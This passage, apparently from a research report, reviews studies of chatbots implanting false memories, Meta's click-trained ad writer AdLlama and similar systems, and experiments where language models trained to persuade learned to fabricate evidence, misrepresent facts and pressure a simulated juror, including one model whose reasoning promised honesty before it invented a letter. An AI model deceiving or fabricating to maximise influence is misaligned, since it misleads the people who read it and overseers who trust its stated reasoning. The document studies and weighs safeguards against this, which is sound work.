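A second experiment from the same group is more relevant, because text optimisers write about products and policies more often than robberies. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article and then assigned them to one of five conditions. The control group did nothing further. The others either read an honest or misleading summary of the article, or discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot.

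Hedrih (2026) writes in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, a report for the psychology news site PsyPost, that each condition had 36 people, divided among articles on elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain. The AI was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Afterwards, participants judged whether 15 points, ten genuine and five false, had appeared in the original article.

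People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest genuine ones. The misleading summary had a much smaller effect. The paper's abstract reports that it caused some increase in false memories, but according to Hedrih the difference from the control and honest conditions was too small to rule out chance. This matters here because a text optimiser's output is much more like a summary than a conversation. With only 36 people per condition, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

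The two chatbot studies had conflicting results on confidence. In this study, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident in their memories, perhaps because they sensed a conflict between the conversation and the article. The researchers tested memory only once, straight afterwards, so it is unclear whether the false memories or the doubts would have lasted.

MIT Media Lab describes a third experiment, in which 200 people saw photographs and later edited versions of them. AI-generated videos made from the edited photographs roughly doubled false recollections. All three studies come from one laboratory and used groups of 36 to 50 people. The misinformation effect is among the better replicated findings in psychology, but the rates reported for chatbots still need to be confirmed in a larger study by another laboratory.

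Bloomberg's *AI Doesn't Just Lie, It Can Make You Believe It* (2025) quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, who worked on all three experiments: "People don't usually question their own memory." This makes a false memory more worrying than an ordinary lie. For example, someone who wants to falsely attribute a claim to a newspaper does not have to forge the page if readers already think they saw the claim there.

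*Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025) measured belief directly. Researchers gave 589 people AI verdicts on news headlines, some with a deceptive explanation attached. The explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than a wrong verdict alone did. The robbery study also found that elaborating on a falsehood had more effect than stating it.

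### Could a tool train for false recall?

The researchers tested deliberate misuse by instructing general-purpose models to mislead participants. Nobody trained the models to maximise false recall, and the models did not learn from the participants' answers.

In the robbery study, fixed wording alone doubled the acceptance of false details, from 10.8% in the control group to 21.6% in the survey group, and the form of delivery raised it further, to 36%. A training loop could in principle build on these effects by using a reward model to learn which phrasings lead people to accept the most false details. It is unknown whether this could push the rate far beyond 36%.

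The GPT-4 group supplied 250 answers about false details, which is plenty for detecting a large difference but far too few for comparing similar wordings. A developer would need roughly 1,500 answers per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 36% to 41%. At five answers per person, that means about 300 people per wording, and somewhat more in practice because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

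A simulated audience would be cheaper, but it may mislead a tool trained on it. *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (Leong, Tomlin and Linzen, 2026) tested whether language models with restricted memory behave like people when facts are repeated or compete with one another. Some of the models matched people's overall accuracy and the size of both effects. But people misremembered facts, whereas the models forgot them, so they got different questions wrong. A tool trained on these models could learn which facts are forgotten but not which false details people will adopt in their place.

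False recall could also arise from small changes in wording across messages. For example, a patient might read a leaflet that says an evening walk "may help" with sleep, then receive a string of reminders that say it "helps". Repetition would make the stronger claim feel truer, and the patient might come to misremember the leaflet as saying "helps". None of these experiments tested a change this small, and its effect on any one reader is probably slight, but a health service that sends millions of reminders would still have reason to check for it.

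### Warnings and corrections

The best time to weaken the illusory truth effect seems to be when someone first meets a claim. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, some people rated how interesting a set of headlines was, and others rated how truthful it was. Later, only the first group judged those headlines more accurate than new ones. In pooled results from Ye and colleagues, the effect was 0.10 when people had judged truth at the outset and 0.47 when they had only read or listened. However, the protection appears to wear off after about two days, and people scrolling through a feed rarely stop to rate anything.

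In the same analysis, general warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. But when people learned that a particular statement was false or came from an unreliable source, repetition on average made it seem less true instead of truer. Simple labels did not reliably help, though this finding is based on only five results.

Loftus and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which warnings given after the misinformation cut its effect on memory by nearly half. Results in individual studies ranged from no benefit to complete protection. Warnings that name the false item work better than general ones. Warnings given in advance can help at first but tend to lose their effect after a long delay.

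*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared several protections in two experiments with 1,223 people. Participants read a ChatGPT-written article arguing for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The researchers call the article misinformation, although it is closer to a one-sided argument on a contested question. The article shifted readers' views whether the byline named a person or ChatGPT.

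ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect. A longer passage explaining why AI output can be biased or false made people trust AI less in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of the article they then read. A correction of the article's content did reduce that influence, and the correction and the passage together eliminated it.

Telling people the purpose of a message may do more than telling them that a machine wrote it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with about 500 people per group, a chatbot persuaded people less when they knew in advance that it was meant to persuade. Nearly all of those who saw a plain AI label remembered it, while 79% of those who saw the disclosure of intent remembered that. In the control group, which saw neither, 29.5% said they remembered an AI label. Most of them knew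 they had been talking to a chatbot and had probably inferred that they had seen a label, the kind of inference that produces many ordinary false memories.

To correct a false claim, someone has to identify it and reach the people who saw it. Rewording the claim may make this harder. Dash and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people held on to a false claim more stubbornly after encountering it in several wordings than after encountering the same wording repeatedly.

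## Meta's advertisement writer trained on clicks

AdLlama is a language model that Meta trained to write Facebook advertisements that people click on. Its reward model learned from the behaviour of real Facebook users, and Meta tested AdLlama with nearly 35,000 advertisers. The evidence that it works is therefore much stronger than for Adobe's memorable advertisements. The trial found a modest rise in clicks but did not measure whether the advertisements were true.

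AdLlama powers Text Generation, a feature of the software that businesses use to buy advertisements from Meta. An advertiser enters a text and the model suggests rewrites, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. The advertiser can run up to five versions of the text at once. When Meta launched the feature in November 2023, its model had only been trained to imitate sample rewrites that followed instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". Jiang and colleagues further trained an improved version of that model on click data, a method they call reinforcement learning with performance feedback.

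### Pairs of texts for the same advertisement

Before Text Generation existed, advertisers could give Meta several versions of a text, all written by people, and let its software find the one that did best. The researchers collected pairs of ads that had the same picture, title and targeting but different main texts, and marked the text with the higher click-through rate as the winner. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, which gave them about 7 million pairs.

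The resulting reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen before, where guessing would give 50%. Some of its errors come from noise in the clicks. Suppose one text has a true click-through rate of 3.0% and another 3.3%. If 2,000 people see each, the better text gets more clicks only about 70% of the time, so even a perfect judge would often disagree with the recorded result. Researchers at Alibaba had the same problem with product titles. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained on products with at most 100 views identified the better title 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% when trained on products with more than 500 views.

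A weak reward model can still be useful in training because random errors tend to cancel out over millions of examples, but the language model will learn any consistent errors. The way Meta collected the data may have introduced some. Its software automatically favours versions that do well, and if it showed two versions to different kinds of people, some of the gap in clicks would reflect the audience, but Jiang and colleagues attribute the whole gap to the text.

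### The training objective

For an original text x and a rewrite y, the training maximises the average value of

r(x, y) - β × KL - α × length(y).

The first term is the reward model's score. The second is the usual penalty for drifting from the original language model, or reference model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities for different wordings have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The third term, weighted by α, penalizes length. The researchers added it because the model tended to write overly long texts.

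The evening-walk reminder shows how much protection the drift penalty gives. In that invented example, "may help" scored 0.9 and "helps" scored 1.4. Suppose these are the only two wordings, the reference model leaves out "may" in 5% of drafts, and there is no length penalty. The objective then has an exact solution, in which the odds that the trained model leaves out "may" are

(0.05/0.95) × exp((1.4 - 0.9)/β).

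The model drops "may" in 13% of drafts when β is 0.5, 39% when β is 0.2, and 89% when β is 0.1. A developer who loosens the penalty to allow livelier prose therefore also allows more overstatement. A length penalty would make the model drop "may" slightly more often, because "helps" is one word shorter than "may help".

The reward model's scores kept rising during training, but the texts eventually became irrelevant or repetitive. To address this, the researchers chose among saved versions of the ad-writing model using a small number of human comparisons and a second reward model trained on different data. This should catch obviously flawed text, but it is less likely to catch a false claim that attracts clicks, because the second reward model also learned from clicks.

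### The trial

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. The researchers then counted views and clicks in Facebook's mobile feed for the direct-response advertisements each advertiser created in those ten weeks. Direct-response advertisements seek an immediate action, such as a purchase, sign-up or donation.

The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296) after adjustment for each advertiser's past rate and other characteristics. It was about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% without AdLlama, or roughly 2,000 extra clicks per million views. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the increase of about 0.7% to 13%, or 200 to 4,100 extra clicks per million views. The unadjusted rates were 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% without it, a difference of 4,000 clicks per million views. AdLlama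 probably increased clicks, but the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their texts (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8), though they did not create more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues see this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations also make the main result harder to interpret, because they give Meta's software more to choose from. That could raise clicks even if the average text were no better, and the trial cannot separate this effect from the effect of better text.

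The researchers describe clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to provide a steady signal. They did not test whether people believed the advertisements or remembered them later, and they report no check on whether the advertisements' claims were accurate. A rewrite that got clicks by promising something the product could not do would have counted as a success.

### Comparisons with human writers

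Meta compared AdLlama with another language model, so the trial does not show whether AdLlama writes better than people. The Alibaba study did compare generated text with human writing: Chen and colleagues generated a million titles for 200,000 products and showed them to shoppers for two weeks alongside the titles people had written. They then trained a language model directly on the resulting pairs, without a separate reward model. They gave more weight to large differences in clicks, and to differences that reappeared in a parallel test with identical settings.

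In a new test on a million other products, the trained model's titles got 4.76% more clicks per view than the human ones. Titles from the same kind of model with simple instructions and no click training got 9.83% fewer. The gain has been smaller in regular use, where the system has raised click-through rates by 1.11% across the platform's full traffic since late 2024. The model was small and is now dated, so a current one might need less training to match human writers, but in this study the advantage came from the click data.

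A more recent Meta system relies less on training and more on live tests. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) used a reward model trained on past randomised experiments to guide an unmodified language model. In their main test, they sent 5.1 million people one of 50 versions of a promotional email, 10 written by people and 40 by the AI system. The best AI version had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human version. That comparison favours the AI system because it had four times as many attempts. Only six of its 40 versions beat the best human version.

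The version the reward model scored highest finished 43rd of the 50, below the average human version, and the eventual winner was only 19th in the model's ranking. Repeated rewriting also reduced the average gain, from 0.355 after one round to 0.160 after three, when Lee and colleagues scored the rewrites with a second reward model that had not guided the rewriting. They therefore used a single round, had people review the candidates, and chose the winner by testing them on readers. Live testing corrects a reward model's errors about which messages readers open, but it would not correct high scores for false claims if readers open those messages too.

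### Adding accuracy to the score

*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Baidu, the Chinese search company, has deployed. The researchers trained a language model to raise the predicted share of views that lead to a click and then a conversion, such as a purchase. The training also penalises factual errors, irrelevant text, and exaggerated or misleading claims. To see what each reward contributed, the researchers added the rewards one at a time and compared the models at the same point in training. In the table, semantic quality combines correctness, relevance and risk control.

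| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversion rate | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| Conversion added | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| Variety of wording added | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| Correctness, relevance and risk added | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| Same rewards, with some penalties tied to individual words | 0.203% | 0.939 |

Training the model for conversions without the quality rewards cut semantic quality by a quarter. Adding those rewards more than restored it, but the final system's predicted conversion rate was 37% below that of the version trained for conversions and variety alone. The real drop may be smaller, since some of the difference could have come from predictor errors that the less constrained model had learned to exploit. In live use, the final system raised the actual conversion rate by 9.19% over Baidu's older system, and 94% of its texts passed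 the company's compliance screening, up from 73%.

This is encouraging evidence that a company can constrain an optimiser and still profit from it. The evidence is less clear on how much the constraint improved truthfulness, because semantic quality covers irrelevance and policy violations as well as factual errors. Some of the penalties also depend on a list of risky words, which can catch familiar exaggerations but not the removal of "may".

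### Other aims and other users

Jiang and colleagues suggest using their method for public awareness campaigns, for example on vaccination or energy use, but a developer could use it just as easily to campaign against vaccination. Nothing in the training objective is specific to advertising, so the same steps would work with petition signatures, donations or answers to a survey question in place of clicks.

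Getting the data is much harder than following the steps. Besides the pairs, Meta used about 5.5 million human-written texts to train the writer. If each text had at least 2,000 views, together they had at least 11 billion. Meta records clicks as part of its business, whereas a developer who wanted to optimise belief would have to ask people what they thought. The abstract for *Improving Meta Generative Ad Text using Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 talk at QCon San Francisco, calls the method "especially powerful when combined with in-house data and performance metrics".

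Meta also controls who sees each advertisement. According to Meta (2026), a new model for matching advertisements to people raised click-through rates on Instagram by 5% for the users it targeted, and conversions by 3%. This gain is about as large as AdLlama's, but an outsider who only had better wording would not get it.

The later Meta study suggests that a smaller system is feasible for some organisations. For their main test, Lee and colleagues trained the reward model on past experiments from a single advertiser's account. In simulations based on the results, about 10,000 views were enough to find a version that beat the best human one. This figure is optimistic, because the simulations treated the measured open rates as exact, and clicks on advertisements are usually rarer than email opens. Still, a company or political organisation with a large mailing list and a record of past tests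 could probably build something similar. An outsider without those resources could buy advertisements and let the platform's tools optimise them.

In the AdLlama trial, advertisers had to select a text before it could run. This helps prevent drift into false claims, because a business usually knows whether a claim about its product is true, but it does not stop an advertiser who wants to deceive people. Jiang and colleagues propose that future reward models also account for how likely advertisers are to select a text. That would reduce falsehood only if advertisers reject false suggestions, which the trial did not examine.

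### Platform tools in 2025 and 2026

Meta has since moved towards automating the whole cycle of making and testing advertisements. Campaign Asia reported in 2025 that the company aimed to let brands create and target advertisements entirely with AI by the end of 2026. In June 2026 Meta began testing a tool that identifies which of a business's advertisements perform well, generates new ones from them and tests the results. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company describing this as "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next". AdLlama learned from a single batch of old data, whereas a tool that keeps learning from its own results could adapt faster, but could also find and repeat a misleading line that happened to work.

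More than 8 million advertisers use Meta's generative AI tools, according to PPC Land's *Meta ad spend returns $4.13 per dollar* (2026), though this figure includes tools for images and video. The article describes an expanded text generator that uses past performance to suggest different angles for a message. It is unclear whether these newer tools use AdLlama's training method.

Human approval is also becoming less certain. PPC Land reports that Meta automatically enrolled REI, an American outdoor retailer, in a tool that alters images. A distorted picture of a bicycle then ran on Instagram for about a week without REI's knowledge. A default setting could let an altered written claim through in the same way. Meta is testing an approval process that would let an advertiser's staff review changes inside the tool. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week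 2026* that Meta also announced in October 2026 that its business assistant would be able to generate parts of advertisements and change their targeting and budgets.

### Rules for AI-written advertisements

The platforms' labelling rules mostly concern pictures and sound. Meta (2025) said its "AI info" labels show when its tools have created or significantly edited images and videos. The label usually appears in a menu that viewers have to open. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires advertisers on these subjects to disclose certain realistic images, video and audio made or altered with AI, and the company rejects advertisements that break this rule. Since June 2026, it has also used software to detect such material.

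Google takes a similar approach. *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026) allows labels inside image and video advertisements, partly to help advertisers follow rules in the European Union, India and New York. Google's *AI Transparency in ads* states that some AI-created content needs no label. The platform rules described here would generally not require an advertiser to disclose that they used a tool like AdLlama to rewrite a paragraph.

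That gap may matter less than it seems. In the experiments on chatbots, telling people that a message was meant to persuade them had a larger effect than telling them that AI produced it, and Facebook already labels advertisements "Sponsored". Neither that label nor an AI label indicates whether a claim is accurate, or that software chose the wording because it attracted clicks.

Restricting who can use the tools would do more. GZERO Media's *New rules for political ads* reports that when Meta introduced its disclosure rule for political ads, it also said it would not offer its AI tools for ads about politics, social issues, health, housing or financial services. It is unclear how much of this policy remains in force, or how strictly Meta applied it. The AdLlama trial included about 1,500 advertisers in healthcare, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, although some of their ads may have been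 about other subjects. If applied strictly, the policy would also rule out using Meta's tools for the vaccination campaigns that its researchers proposed.

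## Two experiments in which training for influence produced more falsehood

Meta's trial of AdLlama measured clicks but not accuracy. Two other research teams measured both influence and accuracy by rewarding small language models for influencing a simulated audience, then counting false or unsupported claims before and after training. The count usually rose, slightly in some tasks and very sharply in others, although both teams had instructed the models to be honest. One team also tested several safeguards and found that directly penalizing deceptive tactics was far more effective than instructions.

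### Competing for customers, votes and likes

In October 2025, researchers described a trade-off they call Moloch's Bargain, named after an essay about competitions that leave everyone worse off. They had language models write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. They gave each model the relevant facts (a product description, a biography or an article) and told it to stay faithful to them.

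The audience consisted of 20 personas played by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each persona read two competing texts and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like. The published examples of personas come from films and include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*, so the audience was not a representative sample of voters.

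The researchers trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using two methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the texts that the audience preferred. Text feedback also trains it to predict what the personas thought of each text. A training run took only an hour or two on a single graphics processor.

The audience then chose between texts from the trained and untrained versions of each model. If training had made no difference, the trained version would have won half the time. The trained version of Llama won 56.3% of the choices, which the researchers' summary reports as a "6.3% increase in sales", although nobody bought anything.

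The summary also pairs some gains and harms that came from different training methods or models. It lists the 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain came from rejection fine-tuning and the rise from text feedback. For elections, the gain came from Llama and the harms from Qwen. The table keeps each model's results together and uses only those from text feedback.

| Task and problem | Qwen: choices won | Qwen: texts with the problem | Llama: choices won | Llama: texts with the problem |
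|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: unsupported figures | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.22% | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections: populist language | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: unsupported figures | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 57.5% | 1.60% → 1.86% | 52.4% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

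The share of Qwen's social media posts with unsupported figures nearly tripled, from about 17 in a thousand to 48. Llama's share fell from 78 in a thousand to 55, even though its posts also became more popular with the audience. Training for likes therefore does not always make a model less accurate.

Some of the other increases were small in absolute terms. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40%, but only from about 9 pitches in a thousand to 13. The published rates move in steps of about 0.1 percentage points, which implies that the researchers tested roughly a thousand texts in each of three runs. With samples of that size, chance could easily explain the change in Qwen's sales pitches, though not the near-tripling on social media.

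The researchers repeated the experiment with personas defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The personas again chose the trained models' text more often, and populist language and misrepresentation increased. On average, however, unsupported figures in campaign statements did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Unsupported figures in Qwen's social media posts rose by 77% with text feedback and fell by 12% with rejection fine-tuning. How much falsehood the training produces seems to depend heavily on the audience and the method.

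### What the researchers counted as false

The researchers call the unsupported figures "disinformation", but they checked only whether a text contained numbers missing from its source, not whether it was meant to deceive. One flagged post gave the death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78. The test would also miss a false claim that contained no numbers. The misrepresentation test is broader and covers cases such as a pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

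A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, applied the tests. The researchers compared its labels with human labels on 20 texts for each problem. The labels agreed on 18 of the 20 texts for four of the problems and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. This is a weak check, because most of these problems appear in only a few texts per hundred.

### The test with human shoppers

The researchers also checked whether real people preferred the trained model's sales pitches. They showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated audience's 55.9%.

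The close match is partly luck. If every choice were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 53% to 59%, but each person made about 24 choices, so it should be wider. Still, the result suggests that a developer can train a text optimiser without any human data and gain a modest advantage with real readers. That makes such tools cheaper to build for both honest and dishonest users.

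After training, the test flagged only about three more of Llama's sales pitches per thousand, while the trained version won about 60 more choices per thousand than an even split would give. Nearly all of this advantage must have come from something other than the misrepresentation the test could detect, such as a livelier style, so the sales experiment does not show that people fell for false claims. An accuracy constraint that removed the flagged pitches would probably have reduced this advantage only slightly.

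### A prosecutor rewarded for changing a juror's mind

The Old Bailey experiment produced a much larger increase in falsehood. The Old Bailey is London's central criminal court, and its published trial records run from 1674 to 1913. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset that breaks these trials into separate items of evidence. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,121 of the cases to train a language model to act as prosecutor and another 100 to test it.

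The fixed list of evidence makes fabrication fairly easy to detect. If the prosecutor mentions a witness, document, object, date or number that appears in neither the list nor the case background, the prosecutor has invented it. In ordinary political or commercial persuasion, a checker would have to find out whether each claim was true.

A second language model played a juror. In each of three rounds, it read the prosecutor's argument and reported the probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral juror began at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%. The prosecutor's reward was how much the juror's belief shifted over the three rounds, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The prosecutor had instructions to be honest about what it presented, but honesty did not affect its reward.

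Wei and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning for 100 steps. With a stubborn juror, Qwen3-4B shifted belief by 0.49 on average before training and Qwen3-8B by 0.37, and training raised both figures to 0.86. After training, both models moved a juror from 10% to about 96% sure of guilt.

Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. By the end of training, nearly every argument to a stubborn juror contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73% of arguments to a neutral juror. The models also more often distorted real evidence, told the juror what probability to believe, and used other tactics that the researchers classed as misaligned.

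In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45%, noting that there was no confession or eyewitness. In the second round, the trained prosecutor said investigators had found a confession in one defendant's handwriting. It also described surveillance video from a pub, although the records in the dataset end in 1913. In a forgery case, the juror was 92% sure of guilt before the final round, but the prosecutor still invented a forensic expert, bank records and a recorded confession.

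The models also fabricated more in tasks they had not trained on. Wei and colleagues tested their prosecutor models in two roles from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025): a seller who persuades a buyer to view a house, and a nutritionist who persuades a patient to adopt healthier habits. In these roles, Qwen3-8B made more than twice as many fabricated claims as before its courtroom training. The nutrition test had only 28 scenarios built from the same five facts, but the housing test had 211. Training a model to be persuasive in one of a company's product lines could therefore make it less truthful in others.

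### Why invention paid

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 arguments made to stubborn jurors to see which tactics were associated with success. Some cases are easy to win by any method, so the researchers first removed the average differences between cases and between experimental set-ups. They then measured how strongly each of 42 tactics correlated with the juror's final belief in guilt. Misrepresentation, fabrication and pressing the juror to adopt a particular belief had some of the strongest positive correlations. Logical argument also correlated with larger belief shifts, so the model could have earned a higher reward honestly, but the reward did not favour honest arguments over dishonest ones.

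These are correlations, and the model may have used certain tactics in arguments that were stronger for other reasons. But the set-up clearly favoured fabrication. The researchers had told the juror that the prosecutor might withhold some evidence but that whatever it revealed would be true. The juror could not check claims and heard no defence lawyer. A real jury would probably doubt a claim that someone had filmed a pub in that period.

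The instructions for the stubborn juror made this worse by requiring overwhelming, corroborated proof. In many cases the real evidence fell short of that standard, but the model could invent what was missing. In its written reasoning on the stolen bag case, the model noted that the juror wanted a confession or direct proof, then introduced the forged note. Scepticism protects people much less if they cannot check what they hear.

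The study's count of manipulation also depends on how it classifies tactics. Wei and colleagues class 11 tactics as misaligned and 31 as aligned. The aligned group includes time pressure, appeals to existing biases, and priming, which they say often works unconsciously. El-Sayed and colleagues would count some uses of these tactics as manipulation because they exploit mental shortcuts. The experiment may therefore understate manipulation in general, and is better evidence about fabrication.

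### Fabrications the model did not recognise

Wei and colleagues found signs that some fabrications were errors, although the invented confession looks like a deliberate lie. They collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training and asked models from each stage whether the claims were true according to the evidence. In one version, they asked the question outside the trial. In another, they replayed the conversation until just before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt and require a truthful answer.

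The models accepted some of the fabricated claims as true. Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, perhaps because they were bolder. But on a fixed set of claims, models from later in training made more mistakes. They also made more mistakes when answering as the prosecutor than when answering outside the trial.

This suggests that training for persuasion made the models worse at recognizing what was in the evidence, and also rewarded them for ignoring it. The courtroom version of the test is harder to interpret because a model that answers "true" may be staying in its role rather than making an error. That explanation is less convincing for mistakes made outside the trial.

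*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a stricter way to separate lies from mistakes. Before each conversation, researchers asked a model playing a customer service agent whether the customer was entitled to, say, a refund. They then gave it a business reason to refuse, without telling it to lie, and looked for deception only when it had answered the earlier question correctly. Of the 18 models they tested, some rarely made false claims and others made them in several kinds of business.

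The same researchers also trained models with rewards that favoured the company, and this did not increase lying by more than chance could explain. This result contrasts with the Old Bailey experiment and shows that rewarding a model for serving one side does not always teach it to lie. Much may depend on how strongly the particular task rewards lying.

### Instructions and honest examples

Wei and colleagues tested whether teaching the prosecutor to argue honestly would prevent the fabrication. They gave it written guidance that defined all 42 tactics and prohibited the 11 misaligned ones. In some versions, before reinforcement learning began, they also trained it on 614 transcripts that contained none of the prohibited tactics. Some came from the model itself and others from GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable OpenAI model.

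The table shows how much each approach reduced the average number of different misaligned tactics per case. It also includes the penalty, which the researchers applied during reinforcement learning.

| Safeguard | When measured | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written guidance | Before reinforcement learning | -6.2% | -13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean transcripts | Before reinforcement learning | -19.2% | -27.2% |
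| Guidance and clean transcripts from GPT-5.4-mini | Before reinforcement learning | -45.1% | -16.4% |
| Guidance and penalty | After 200 steps | -56.7% | -55.3% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini transcripts and penalty | After 200 steps | -72.1% | -60.5% |

Guidance and clean transcripts reduced misaligned tactics at first, but the tactics quickly returned once the researchers began rewarding belief shift alone. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still behaved somewhat better than the others.

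The formula used earlier for the walking reminder helps explain why. Training multiplies the odds of a wording by exp(d/β), where d is its advantage in reward and β is the weight of the drift penalty, which Wei and colleagues set at 0.01. If fabrication raised the reward by 0.1, training would eventually multiply its odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. Even if good instructions had cut fabrication from 50% of drafts to 10% before training, the formula would put it above 99.9% in the end. This is only an illustration, because the actual training rescaled the rewards and stopped long before that point. But it shows that changing a model's initial tendencies does little if the reward keeps favoring fabrication.

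In one transcript, the guidance did not stop the prosecutor from inventing evidence. The defendant was accused of assaulting an attorney in November 1849. In its reasoning, the prosecutor listed the legitimate tactics it would use and noted that it would make no false claims. It then invented a letter from the attorney's secretary and presented it as proof that the defendant had threatened the attorney. The letter does not support the accusation, because the threat in it is addressed to the defendant. A developer who read only the model's stated plan would have thought the safeguard was working.

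### Making deception expensive

A penalty changes what the training rewards. Leaving out the small format bonus, Wei and colleagues calculated the reward as

reward = belief shift - 0.3 × number of misaligned tactics.

Suppose a deceptive argument raises the juror's belief by 0.8 and uses two misaligned tactics, while an honest argument raises it by 0.4. Without the penalty, the deceptive argument gets twice the reward. With the penalty of 0.3 per tactic, its reward falls to 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2 while the honest argument's stays at 0.4, so training favours the honest argument. Any penalty above 0.2 per tactic would reverse the ranking in this example.

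The formula has a weakness because it counts kinds of tactic rather than individual false claims. A prosecutor gets the same 0.3 penalty for fabrication whether it invents one document or six. If six invented documents raise the juror's belief by 0.8 and the argument uses no other misaligned tactic, it scores 0.5 and beats the honest argument. Penalizing each false claim would close this gap, but it would also make the training more sensitive to mistakes in the count.

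The penalty cut misaligned tactics by more than half, as the table shows. Most of the reduction came from coercive tactics, such as instructing the juror what to believe. Distortions of fact were harder to remove, perhaps partly because the penalty for fabrication was flat. The researchers' definition of misrepresentation includes presenting a tentative finding as definite, which a text optimiser does if it changes "may help" to "helps" in a health reminder.

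The models trained to be more honest also gained less persuasiveness. With guidance and the penalty, training raised the average belief shift by 27.3% for Qwen3-4B and 26.0% for Qwen3-8B. Training on belief shift alone raised it by about 76% and 132%, although from a slightly different starting point, because those models had not received the guidance. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's clean transcripts improved the tradeoff between honesty and persuasion, with gains of 31.0% and 48.5%. Starting from the models' own clean transcripts helped little. Wei and colleagues judge the best versions comparable to GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, two much more capable OpenAI models, in how they balance persuasion against misaligned tactics.

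The improvement carried over to the housing and nutrition conversations, and to a juror played by a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the stolen bag case, a prosecutor trained with the penalty and GPT-5.4-mini's transcripts relied on real evidence and still moved the juror from 10% to 82% in two rounds. It did so partly by omitting testimony that one defendant's wife had carried the bag into her own room. That testimony made the case against the men less clear. The game's rules allow a prosecutor to choose its evidence, and selective omission is not on the list of misaligned tactics. An advertiser could also mislead readers by omission, without making any false statements.

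Abdulhai and colleagues tried a penalty better suited to this problem, based on how far the model moved the listener's beliefs from the truth. Suppose a house has no garage and the buyer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. If the seller's vague talk about ample storage raises this to 90%, the buyer's error has grown from 0.5 to 0.9, even if every sentence was technically true. They added up these changes over all the features of the house and divided by the number of times the seller spoke. Across 60 conversations, this measure had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of how deceptive the speaker was, compared with 0.67 for a count of deceptive statements.

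Abdulhai and colleagues used the measure to train a small Llama model on the housing task. It scored 0.11 for misleading the buyer, compared with 0.49 for the standard version of the same model, and 0.40 for persuading the buyer, compared with 0.53. That drop in persuasion of about a quarter would matter to most sellers, though they say there was no significant sacrifice in performance. A model that had only imitated filtered examples persuaded almost as well as the standard version, scoring 0.52, and scored 0.25 for misleading the buyer. The Old Bailey results suggest that this advantage might not last if someone then trained the model on persuasion alone.

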